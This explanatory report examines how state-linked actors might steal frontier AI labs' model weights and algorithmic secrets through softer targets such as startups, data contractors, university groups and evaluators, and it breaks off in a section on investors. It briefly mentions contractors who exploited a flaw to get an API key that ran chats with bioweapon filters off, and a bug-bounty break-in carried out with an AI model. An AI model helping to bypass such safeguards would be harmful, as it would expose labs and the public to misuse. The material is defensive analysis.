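# Startups, university labs and data contractors as softer targets than frontier AI labs

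## Who works around the frontier AI labs, and what do they know?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They depend on cloud companies that supply computers, firms that sell training examples or software, university groups whose ideas and graduates the labs take up, and independent testers who try new models before their public release. Each holds some part of what a rival company or foreign state would want from the lab, and many are small and have no security staff. A state-linked actor, meaning a spy or hacker who works for a government or in its interest, may therefore have more success approaching the people around a lab than the lab itself.

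The most obvious thing to steal is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers. A thief could also take unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge algorithmic insights; a plainer name is algorithmic secrets. It includes the design of a model, the curation of its data, the methods that improve it after its main training and the engineering that makes it cheaper to run. These secrets are harder to protect than weights, which a lab can keep in a few known places, because they are spread across code, slide decks, chat logs and the memories of everyone who worked on them.

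### One model, from idea to release

Suppose a lab is building a model under the project name Heron. The name and the details are invented, but the stages are typical.

Heron starts as an idea, such as a more efficient way for several copies of a model to share what they learn during a long task. The idea may come from a doctoral student who spent a summer at the lab, or from a professor who advises it one day a week. At this point the university group has an unpublished draft, a folder of failed experiments, and a fair idea of which people at the lab care about the problem. It doesn't have anything close to the finished model, because academic experiments mostly run on small models or ones anyone can download.

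The lab's researchers then try the idea at small scale, and their code and notes pass through other companies' products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the vendors through which secrets could leak: cloud providers, makers of collaboration tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, makers of security products that can read the codebase, and consultants with access to technical systems. Some of these suppliers are startups a few years old. A startup that sells a coding assistant or a tool for tracking experiments may hold login tokens for a lab's code, and startup founders who came from a lab know some of its methods.

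The lab next does the main training run, which is long and uses a very large number of chips. Google has its own data centres, but other labs rely heavily on a cloud partner. The weights are then stored in the partner's buildings, even where encryption and contracts keep its staff from reading them. The partner also knows how many chips the lab has booked and for how long, which is a decent guide to the model's size and completion date.

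After the main run, the lab teaches Heron particular skills, and data contractors do much of this work. Contractors such as Mercor, which has itself been breached, hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write tasks and grade answers. The lab sends them task specifications and rubrics, which are written scoring guides that human or machine graders use to judge answers. Startups sell practice environments, such as a mock accounting program in which the model attempts jobs and software scores the results. Suppliers at this stage can also do harm without stealing anything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, counts a model's inputs and outputs among a lab's critical assets because an attacker could plant poisoned examples in the inputs or use the outputs to train an imitation.

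Before release, the lab opens Heron to outside evaluators. Some get only a login and a short testing window, while others see much more. Staff at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, saw extensive internal material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The blog analysis *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed identifiable gains to human research, withheld the details as "research-sensitive", and added that external reviewers had received more.

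Evaluators may also know where a lab is weak. Irregular sells red-teaming (mock attacks), model evaluation, security assessment and auditing to frontier labs and governments, according to the disclosure statement in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A firm that does such work well will have a list of unfixed vulnerabilities. Evaluators' access is growing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

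On release day, a lab's cloud partner may serve the model to customers, and a few chosen startups launch products they built on it in advance. Those startups were given early access keys and the release date, which they promised to keep secret.

| Organisation | Model weights | Know-how | Access, people and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Rarely the lab's; sometimes its own | Its own methods; practice environments; what its founders learned at a lab | Login tokens, early access keys, launch dates |
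| University group | Small research models | Unpublished drafts, joint projects, failed experiments | Who works on what, who is about to join a lab |
| Data contractor | None, as a rule | Rubrics, task specifications, the mix of skills a lab is ordering | Project names, client logins, identities of expert workers |
| Outside evaluator | Usually none; it queries the model remotely | Test results, weaknesses in safeguards, sometimes internal research evidence | Pre-release access, release timing |
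| Cloud partner | Yes, on its machines | Research code and data that the lab stores there | Administrator credentials, booked capacity |

Only the cloud partner regularly has the weights on its premises. An attacker who wanted only the weights would care about the other four mainly as a way into the systems that hold them.

### Why know-how can matter as much as weights

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief a working model at once, with years of work in one file, although nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft from a frontier lab. A stolen training method doesn't include a model to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Somebody who had obtained this technique before its publication could have used it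 to make each of their later models much more useful.

The thief needs chips, data and engineers to profit from this, or a buyer who has them. The Chinese company DeepSeek, though not a case of theft, shows that even a developer with good methods needs a lot of hardware. Public reports suggest that its V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of better algorithms. Yet analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

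Even the lowest of the estimates below attributes a large share of AI progress to better methods, though the exact share is uncertain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Outside estimates give methods a smaller share. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023 the computation needed for a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year, while the computation that developers put into frontier models grew about fivefold a year, so added computation contributed somewhat more than methods did. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a newer estimate of the yearly saving, about sixfold, which would make the two contributions roughly equal. Kaplan can see internal figures that outsiders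 cannot, and he also writes that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. Such errors would lead outsiders to credit computation with gains that came from better methods.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. As Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress comes from trying ideas to see which ones work, and that takes compute. A thief who learns that a method works at full scale gets the result of those experiments without paying for them. A list of methods that failed is valuable for the same reason, and people tend to discuss failed experiments freely.

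Part of the know-how concerns data, so it is relevant to the contractors. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of model recipe and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. This lends some support to the idea that knowing what to teach a model is worth stealing, but the test was small and covered text gathered for the main training run, not the expert-written tasks that data contractors sell.

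Leopold Aschenbrenner raised this worry early, in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger, and that people could pass on many of them in a short conversation. Participants in RAND's 2025 expert workshop similarly said that some of the field's most important ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

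### How long a secret lasts

Much of this knowledge loses its value when a competitor finds the same trick, the lab or a former employee publishes it, or a better method replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they do not try to identify which.

Suppose a secret cuts the computation needed for a given capability tenfold, the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate of what such secrets are worth. If ordinary progress cuts that computation by a factor *r* each year, a follower without the secret would need roughly ln 10 / ln *r* years to achieve the same saving. That is about 25 months if *r* is three and about 15 months at Epoch AI's figure of six. Followers may move faster, because they are repeating what others have shown to be possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*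 (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold reduction a year for models from 2023 to 2025, which would shrink the lead to between seven and ten months.

These figures need some care because they describe the efficiency of whole models, and the catch-up rate includes whatever followers learned from publications, from imitating other models' outputs, or from leaks. A thief can also combine the stolen method with ordinary progress and stay ahead of an honest follower until the follower finds the same method. Still, seven months to two years seems a reasonable order of magnitude for the lead a very good secret gives, and most secrets would give a shorter one.

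Other assets lose their value at different rates. A release date is worthless after the release, and a password works until somebody changes it. A rubric is most revealing while the lab is still training on it. Knowledge of people stays useful longest, because a researcher who is in debt or has family within a foreign government's reach will probably still be in that position when the current model is obsolete.

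### How fragments combine

Much of the information held by the surrounding organisations looks too dull to protect. In the Heron example, a worker at a data contractor copies a rubric with "heron" in the file name. It awards points when a model divides a week-long engineering job among several copies of itself, and deducts them when one copy accepts another's work unchecked. An intruder in a startup's sales records finds an order for a simulated chip-design program, due in February, with the customer reference "Heron". At a conference dinner, a doctoral student mentions that the Heron team wants to hire four people by January, all from the two university groups that study shared memory for AI agents.

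Each fragment alone has many innocent explanations, but the project name links them and rules out most of those explanations. An analyst could infer that the lab's next model will probably work in teams, that its makers care about chip design, that shared memory is likely part of the method, and that training on these tasks will start around February. Any of these inferences could be wrong; the order might be for a side experiment, for example. But they are good enough to decide whom to approach next, and the two university groups would be an obvious place to start.

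A harmless real case followed Kaplan's article, which Anthropic published deliberately. The company had disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, without saying which. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov combined the word "most" with public information about the models to infer that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0, were probably below that threshold. His guess may be wrong, but it took about a day and required no private information.

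RAND recommends compartmentalisation inside a lab, dividing the secrets so that few people see more than one part. Suppliers are hard to fit into this scheme because a data contractor with several labs as customers may hold fragments from all of them. A project name can hide the purpose of the work from a casual reader, but if everyone uses the same name, it will help a determined reader connect the fragments.

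### The five RAND levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, an earlier RAND report (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), introduced the scale usually used to describe how well a lab protects itself. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest class of attacker that a developer at each level could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of one operation |
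|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider needs far less |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
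| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while a system at SL5 need only plausibly be said to thwart most of their operations. Thiergart and colleagues want frontier labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

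Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale from weights to algorithmic secrets. A lab can be at different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods. The lower levels mostly require basic security practices. At SL2, a lab keeps weights only on servers, encrypts its devices and shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights. SL3 adds screening of new staff and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. By SL5, the measures for protecting secrets include travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site living quarters. The benchmarks are based on expert judgement, from twenty people in the case of secrets, and RAND does not offer them as a compliance standard.

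The scale also describes the lab's own measures and includes suppliers mainly as routes of attack. If a lab guards a training method at SL4 but sends half of it to a contractor whose defences would stop only an amateur, the SL4 rating is no longer a good guide to how secure that half is.

### What makes a target softer

A softer target is an organisation from which an attacker can take valuable information with fewer resources or less risk than from a frontier lab. Weak security alone does not make an organisation a softer target, because it may hold nothing that an attacker such as a foreign AI programme wants. Comparing targets means weighing the value of the information, the resources needed to get it and the risk of discovery.

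One can write the attacker's expected gain as *pV* − *C* − *qL*, where *V* is the value of the information, *p* the chance of obtaining it, *C* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance of exposure and *L* the damage from exposure, such as lost agents, hacking tools that no longer work, and sanctions. In an invented example, a lab's training recipe is worth 100, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting it, the attempt costs 5, and there is an even chance of exposure, which would do 4 in damage. The expected gain is 10 − 5 − 2 = 3. A contractor's rubrics are worth only 10, but the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of getting them at a cost of 1, with a one-in-ten chance of the same damage. That gives an expected gain of 8 − 1 − 0.4 = 6.6, which makes the contractor the better choice. If the recipe were worth 200, the lab would be the better choice, with an expected gain of 13. A patient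 state may therefore prefer to target the lab even when the contractor is a softer target.

If a supplier's password opens the lab's systems, breaking into the supplier is worth nearly as much to an attacker as breaking into the lab. Using the supplier this way is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victim through a supplier, a contractor or software the victim relies on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which began with credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

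The appeal of a softer target also depends on the attacker. For the price of one $10 million operation, the size that SL4 is meant to stop, an attacker could pay for a thousand at SL2's $10,000 ceiling. A criminal group can't afford to attack a lab at SL4, but it may be able to afford an attack on the lab's suppliers. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred $10 million operations a year. The money saved by attacking a contractor matters little to them, and the stronger reason to attack one is that nobody may be watching.

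## How much weaker is their security, and why?

The largest labs now employ people to monitor security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the Financial Times's findings from that November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Aristedes Mahairas, who became its global head of corporate security in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices, and its public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval to enter.

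Much of this effort concerns people rather than computers. In the filing for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. The company says it responds with strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. These descriptions come from the companies and from people familiar with their plans, so they don't establish how well the measures work. They do show how many people a lab can pay to work on security, whereas a twelve-person startup that supplies the same lab may not pay anyone to do so.

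### How hard the labs are to rob

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on the RAND scale, which is too low to stop a leading state's intelligence service. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has closely studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

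Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is fair, because an outsider can learn a good deal from published policies and former employees but can't easily check whether a particular control works, and so may rate a company too high or too low. Anthropic's own account isn't much more reassuring, though. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic published in August, the company aims its current protections at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of defending against these attackers.

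Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is separate from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. ASL-3 originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but in May 2025 Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3.

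Anthropic's controls are nonetheless far beyond what a small firm would have. The blog post lists ten, though Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them. For instance, two people must approve access to the weights, holders of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and a cap on outgoing bandwidth slows any attempt to copy the weights. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the cap is ten megabits a second. Copying them would take more than 18 days, which gives somebody time to notice. A 50-kilobyte rubric could be copied at the same speed in 0.04 seconds. So the bandwidth cap, one of the better defences for weights, is nearly useless for the small documents that a lab's suppliers hold.

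The labs' ordinary systems can also have holes. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a rival's model, as CBS News recounts in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. This was not a theft. According to Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find and report flaws. Getting into one system is also not the same as reaching the weights, and the case doesn't by itself contradict the SL3 rating. But three people are far fewer than the ten professionals RAND has in mind at SL3, and attackers can use the same kind of AI help against a startup that has never invited anyone to test its defences.

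Moving up the scale would cost the labs money and slow them down. Rosen's list of necessary steps includes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that these steps could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, still thinks the labs could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies have already brought security upgrades forward from "several years out" and are restricting access to cryptographic research. Those upgrades prepare for attackers who can break today's encryption, and will do little to protect against bribed employees.

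The frontier labs are harder targets than the firms around them, but they are still not hard targets for a state. A state that can steal from a lab directly has less need to go through one of those firms.

### What the figures say about small firms

The best-known British figures come from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on physical and personnel security. *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property*, a UK government press release of July 2025, cites NPSA findings that 39% of companies had only one protective security or cyber measure in place, and 55% did no pre-employment screening, meaning checks on a candidate's identity, history and references before access is granted. The release doesn't give the sample size or the companies' industries, so the figures are a rough guide. If the 55% figure held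 for a lab's suppliers, a lab with ten small suppliers could expect five or six of them to hire people without these checks.

Large companies report breaches more often than smaller ones, but this may be partly because they detect more of them. In the UK's 2025–26 Cyber Security Breaches Survey, 43% of all businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, against 69% of large ones, according to the May newsletter of DSIT (2026), the British technology department. Large companies probably attract more attacks because they have more staff to deceive and more to steal, but they also have more people looking for breaches. A company without logs or a security officer can report only the attacks that somebody happens to notice, and a quiet theft of documents is easy to miss.

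Figures on preparation avoid this problem. The survey's 2024 edition, now somewhat old, compared businesses by size:

| Measure in place | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Board member responsible for cyber security | 30% | 63% |
| Formal incident response plan | 22% | 73% |
| Reviews risks from immediate suppliers | 11% | 48% |

Most British businesses have fewer than ten employees, so the first column mainly describes very small firms. The widest relative gap is in supplier checks. A lab might vet its data contractor carefully, while the contractor never checks the recruitment agency, payroll service or small software firm it relies on.

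Few such figures are specific to AI companies. In the 2025–26 survey, 31% of businesses were adopting or exploring AI, and 76% of those said they had no cyber security practices to manage the risks. But these are firms that use AI, and most have nothing to do with a frontier lab. The British figures don't show whether AI startups are better or worse protected than the average small business. They could be better protected because their staff understand computers and their customers may ask hard questions about security, or worse protected because they are younger, grow faster and hold things that a foreign intelligence service would pay for.

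### Why small firms spend so little

Security costs small companies more per employee because much of the cost is fixed. A security officer paid a hypothetical £120,000 a year costs a company of 5,000 people £24 per employee, and a company of 20 people £6,000 per employee. The small company could hire someone for half a day a week instead, but an intrusion may well happen when that person isn't working. Much of the cost of monitoring software, written procedures and a secure way of issuing laptops also comes before the first employee benefits.

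Time is even scarcer. A startup with a year's money has to show a working product before the money runs out, and nearly every security precaution takes time from the people building it. In a team of eight who swap jobs every week, the quickest arrangement is to give everyone the administrator password. The team then grows to forty and the password stays the same, because changing it was never the most urgent task. If tighter access controls could slow companies as rich as OpenAI and Anthropic, they will hurt a startup sooner.

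Founders also tend to work on what other people can see. An investor can look at revenue and a customer can try the product, but neither can easily tell good security from a well-written security policy. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that buyers who can't judge security won't pay extra for it, so sellers have little reason to supply it. However, a startup that sells to banks may have to answer a long security questionnaire before it gets a contract, and a frontier lab can demand the same of its suppliers.

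Some workers have never met anyone at the company. According to Ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people did human feedback work for Anthropic through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. Anthropic's strict vetting of its own employees didn't extend to this much larger group. One practical reason for such an arrangement is that a thorough background check can take weeks, which makes little sense for a task that lasts days. Another is that the worker may live in a country where the employer can't look up records. Remote work also makes it harder to notice that the person doing the job isn't the person who passed the interview.

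All of these causes matter more because a startup often doesn't bear all the harm from its own breaches. When a breach at a supplier exposes a lab's documents, the supplier may lose a contract and some reputation, while the lab loses its lead over competitors. If a stolen method helps a hostile state, the public bears some of the harm too.

### How much is a startup's security worth to it?

Economists have a standard way to put this in numbers. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb introduced it in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let *p* be the yearly chance of a breach if a company spends nothing more on security, *D* the damage from a breach, *z* the extra yearly spending and *S*(*z*) the chance of a breach that remains after it. The company's net gain from spending is

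(*p* − *S*(*z*)) × *D* − *z*.

An organisation should keep spending on security until the last pound cuts its expected loss by one pound, because any further spending would cost more than it saves.

How much this comes to depends on how quickly money reduces the risk. Suppose every extra pound removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that *S*(*z*) = *p*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how effective the spending is. The best level of spending is then ln(*apD*) / *a*. Writing *x* for *apD* and dividing by the expected loss, *pD*, gives the share of the expected loss that is worth spending:

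*z* / (*pD*) = ln *x* / *x*.

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *x* equals e. The share is lower when security spending works very well, because a small amount is enough, and when it works badly, because there's little point in buying much of it. Gordon and Loeb proved that the 1/e limit also holds for a second family of risk curves.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a startup has a 20% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it £2 million. Its expected loss is £400,000 a year, and dividing by e gives a ceiling of about £147,000 on what it should spend on security. If the ceiling is also the best amount to spend, spending it lowers the chance of a breach only to about 7.4%, and spending more would not be worthwhile for the startup.

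If the same breach would also cost a customer, such as a frontier lab, £200 million, the total expected loss is 20% of £202 million, or £40.4 million, and the ceiling rises to about £14.9 million. The best amount for the two companies together is well below that ceiling. If money reduces the risk as quickly as before, it is about £826,000, which would cut the chance of a breach to less than 0.1%. The startup stops at £147,000, which leaves its customer with an expected loss of £14.7 million a year. In this example, another £679,000 would remove nearly all of that loss. Real security spending probably doesn't keep working that well, since some risks, such as a trusted employee who changes sides, are hard to reduce.

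Making the startup liable for the customer's loss wouldn't necessarily close the gap. If the company is worth £2 million, its owners can't lose much more than that, even if the contract makes the company liable for more.

The model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the company knows the chance and the cost of a breach, cares only about averages, and makes one decision for one period, and that each additional pound of spending does less good than the one before. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't react, but a foreign intelligence service can move to another supplier when the first improves its security. Few startups could estimate *p* to within a factor of three, so £147,000 is better understood as an order of magnitude than as a budget.

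The 37% ceiling doesn't hold for every reasonable risk curve either. Gordon and Loeb left that question open, and in 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve that meets their conditions but justifies spending up to half the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, the share rose close to 100%. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the ceiling holds whenever the logarithm of *S*(*z*) is convex, which roughly means that each extra pound removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the pound before it.

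A simple counterexample is a measure that a company can't buy in part. If £300,000 pays for a security officer and a monitoring system that together remove the startup's whole risk, and any smaller sum achieves nothing, the spending is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss of £400,000, even though it is 75% of that loss. This example breaks the assumption of steadily diminishing returns, and it closely resembles the fixed costs that small companies face. A very small company may realistically have to choose between spending well above the ceiling and spending almost nothing.

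### What happens when an employee gets an odd message

A lack of money doesn't fully explain their weaker security, because one of the missing defences is cheap. In a hypothetical case, an engineer works at a fifteen-person startup that sells practice environments to frontier labs. A consultancy she has never heard of offers her $500 for an hour's call about trends in AI training. Such calls are common and often legal, so she accepts. On the second call, the consultancy asks narrower questions, such as which skills the labs are ordering this quarter and when the largest customer wants delivery.

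She now suspects that something is wrong. At a frontier lab she could tell the security team, but her startup doesn't have one. She could tell the founder, who is trying to close a funding round and might not welcome the distraction. That conversation could be even more awkward if the questions came from a possible investor, whose money the founder would want.

She has also taken the money. To report the second call, she would have to admit to the first, and she may have broken her contract without realising it. The longer she waits, the worse the admission looks, and a patient recruiter can use that against her.

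Suppose she decides to report the call outside the company anyway. Nobody has broken into a computer, so a cyber security agency seems the wrong place, and she has no obvious crime to take to the police. She doesn't know whether an intelligence service wants to hear about a slightly strange phone call. Legal duties to report, where they exist, mostly cover breaches that have already happened. She blocks the caller and says nothing, and the caller tries somebody at another supplier.

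A single lost report does little harm, since the call may have been innocent, but when many are lost, nobody can see a pattern. In an example with invented percentages, the same consultancy approaches 20 people at different suppliers. Half of them find the approach odd, 40% of those tell somebody at work, and 30% of those colleagues report it to an agency. Each approach then has a 6% chance of being reported to the agency. If the cases are independent, there is about a 34% chance that the agency receives at least two reports, enough for an analyst to connect them. If 80% of those who were suspicious told somebody at work, the chance would be about 71%, which suggests that improving a single step can matter.

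An incident at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors shows how much detecting a breach can depend on someone reporting it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a company's models. The route stayed open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

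A small company can set up an internal reporting channel in an afternoon. It needs to name one person who takes reports, and a second in case a report concerns the first. It should tell staff to keep the messages, stop replying and avoid confronting the sender. The hardest part is convincing staff that they won't get into trouble if they report promptly, even if they have already answered a question they shouldn't have. If a founder loses their temper at the first person who reports something, other staff will probably not come forward.

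Outside the company, the official routes differ between the Five Eyes countries, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand:

| Country | Suspicious approach or possible spying | Computer break-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI, through a local field office or its online tip form | FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
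| United Kingdom | MI5, through its public contact form or telephone line | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Canada | Canadian Security Intelligence Service, or the national security line of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security |
| Australia | National Security Hotline, which passes reports to the domestic intelligence service, ASIO, and the police | ReportCyber, run by the Australian Signals Directorate |
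| New Zealand | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service | National Cyber Security Centre |

Anyone can use these routes, and callers don't need proof. But each country divides the work between at least two bodies, and an approach to an employee may turn into a break-in a week later. Someone who lives in one country and works for a startup registered in a second, which serves a lab in a third, has even more bodies to choose from.

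Suppliers could also report to the lab, which is probably best able to judge which questions are revealing. But they have a reason not to, because telling a customer that a stranger has been asking about its orders could lose them the next contract. A lab that wants these reports would have to make clear that reporting early counts in a supplier's favour. The startup can put one name and telephone number on the page employees read on their first day, so that they don't have to choose which agency to contact.

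## How are AI startups infiltrated?

An outsider can get into an AI startup in at least four ways: by applying for a job, offering to invest, using a password that somebody left in public, or befriending an engineer. Court records document North Korea's role in the job applications. States have also used stolen passwords and approached employees online to get into other companies, though the best-documented victims are not AI startups. The concern about investors is based mainly on official warnings.

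### False job applicants

North Korea has trained thousands of programmers to win remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The worker, often in China or Russia, builds a CV around a stolen or rented American identity. If the employer wants a video interview, the worker may pay an American to appear in it. The company then posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running alongside many others in a "laptop farm". A small device lets the worker operate the laptop from abroad, so the employer sees a login from the United States. The wages pass through a shell company, and most of the money goes to the regime.

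The scheme works because few employers confirm that the person they interviewed owns the identity on the documents and is the one doing the work. Many small firms don't screen new hires, and ordinary screening can miss a stolen identity because the records check returns the real owner's clean history. KnowBe4, an American security company, hired a North Korean for its internal AI team in July 2024 despite interviews, a background check and references. According to Fox Business' *Security firm experiencing nightmare after learning remote employee is North Korean hacker*, the new hire's laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 says it lost no data, but a startup that doesn't monitor its laptops could have taken much longer to notice.

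It is hard to say how often this happens at AI companies. In *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, a report for the login software company Okta, Conant and Tilley (2025) linked more than 130 false identities to over 6,500 job interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. They saw a "marked increase" in interviews at AI-focused organisations from mid-2023, but their AI category includes ordinary businesses adding AI to existing products. They think the applicants were probably following the hiring boom rather than targeting AI firms for their secrets.

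The 2026 figures cover broader groups. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, attributed 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations in the technology sector to the North Korean group behind the false workers. In these operations, a person carries out the intrusion rather than automated malware. *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns* (Gerut, 2026) reports an estimate from Endorsed, a startup that screens job candidates, that 47% of recent applications for remote IT jobs in the US show patterns associated with the scheme, up from 11% in the third quarter of 2024. The matching percentages are a coincidence. Endorsed's figure needs more caution because the company profits from alarm about fake applicants, and a suspicious pattern doesn't prove that an applicant is North Korean.

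Most of these applications fail. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports a year of figures from Material Security, which monitors companies' hiring and files. Of 2,429 suspected false identities used to contact companies, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, or about one in 90, reached onboarding, where a company sends an offer letter or sets up equipment. The scheme can still be profitable because applicants can use the same false identity at many companies. One identity appeared at 19 organisations, and an applicant using another was finishing the paperwork for one job while pursuing seven others.

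The money in the criminal cases comes mostly from wages. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged 14 people over a scheme that had allegedly collected about $3 million from more than 70 companies since 2019, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026). That averages roughly $43,000 a company, less than many American programmers earn in a year. In *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike describes the workers as opportunists who apply for any open job and whose task is to raise revenue.

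The best-documented theft of AI-related technology happened during another wage fraud. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. Between January and April 2024, an overseas participant also opened files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included information marked as subject to American export controls on military technology. The department doesn't describe the contractor as a startup or say whether anyone ordered the theft.

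Wage fraud at a startup can turn into spying or extortion, because the worker has the same login whatever the motive. Gerut reports that some of the workers share intelligence with North Korea's hackers. Others, after being dismissed, demand money from the company and threaten to use the data they took. Otto notes that, according to the FBI, some workers hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the programming. An employer's code may therefore reach people whom neither the employer nor North Korea has vetted.

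### Investors who look before they buy

After a first meeting, a startup raising money usually gives prospective investors access to a data room, an online folder where they can check its claims. The folder may hold customer contracts, revenue by customer, staff names and salaries, and a plan for the next product. An investor's technical adviser may also question the lead engineer for an hour or two. If the startup supplies a frontier lab, its sales forecast may show which skills the lab is ordering and when it wants them.

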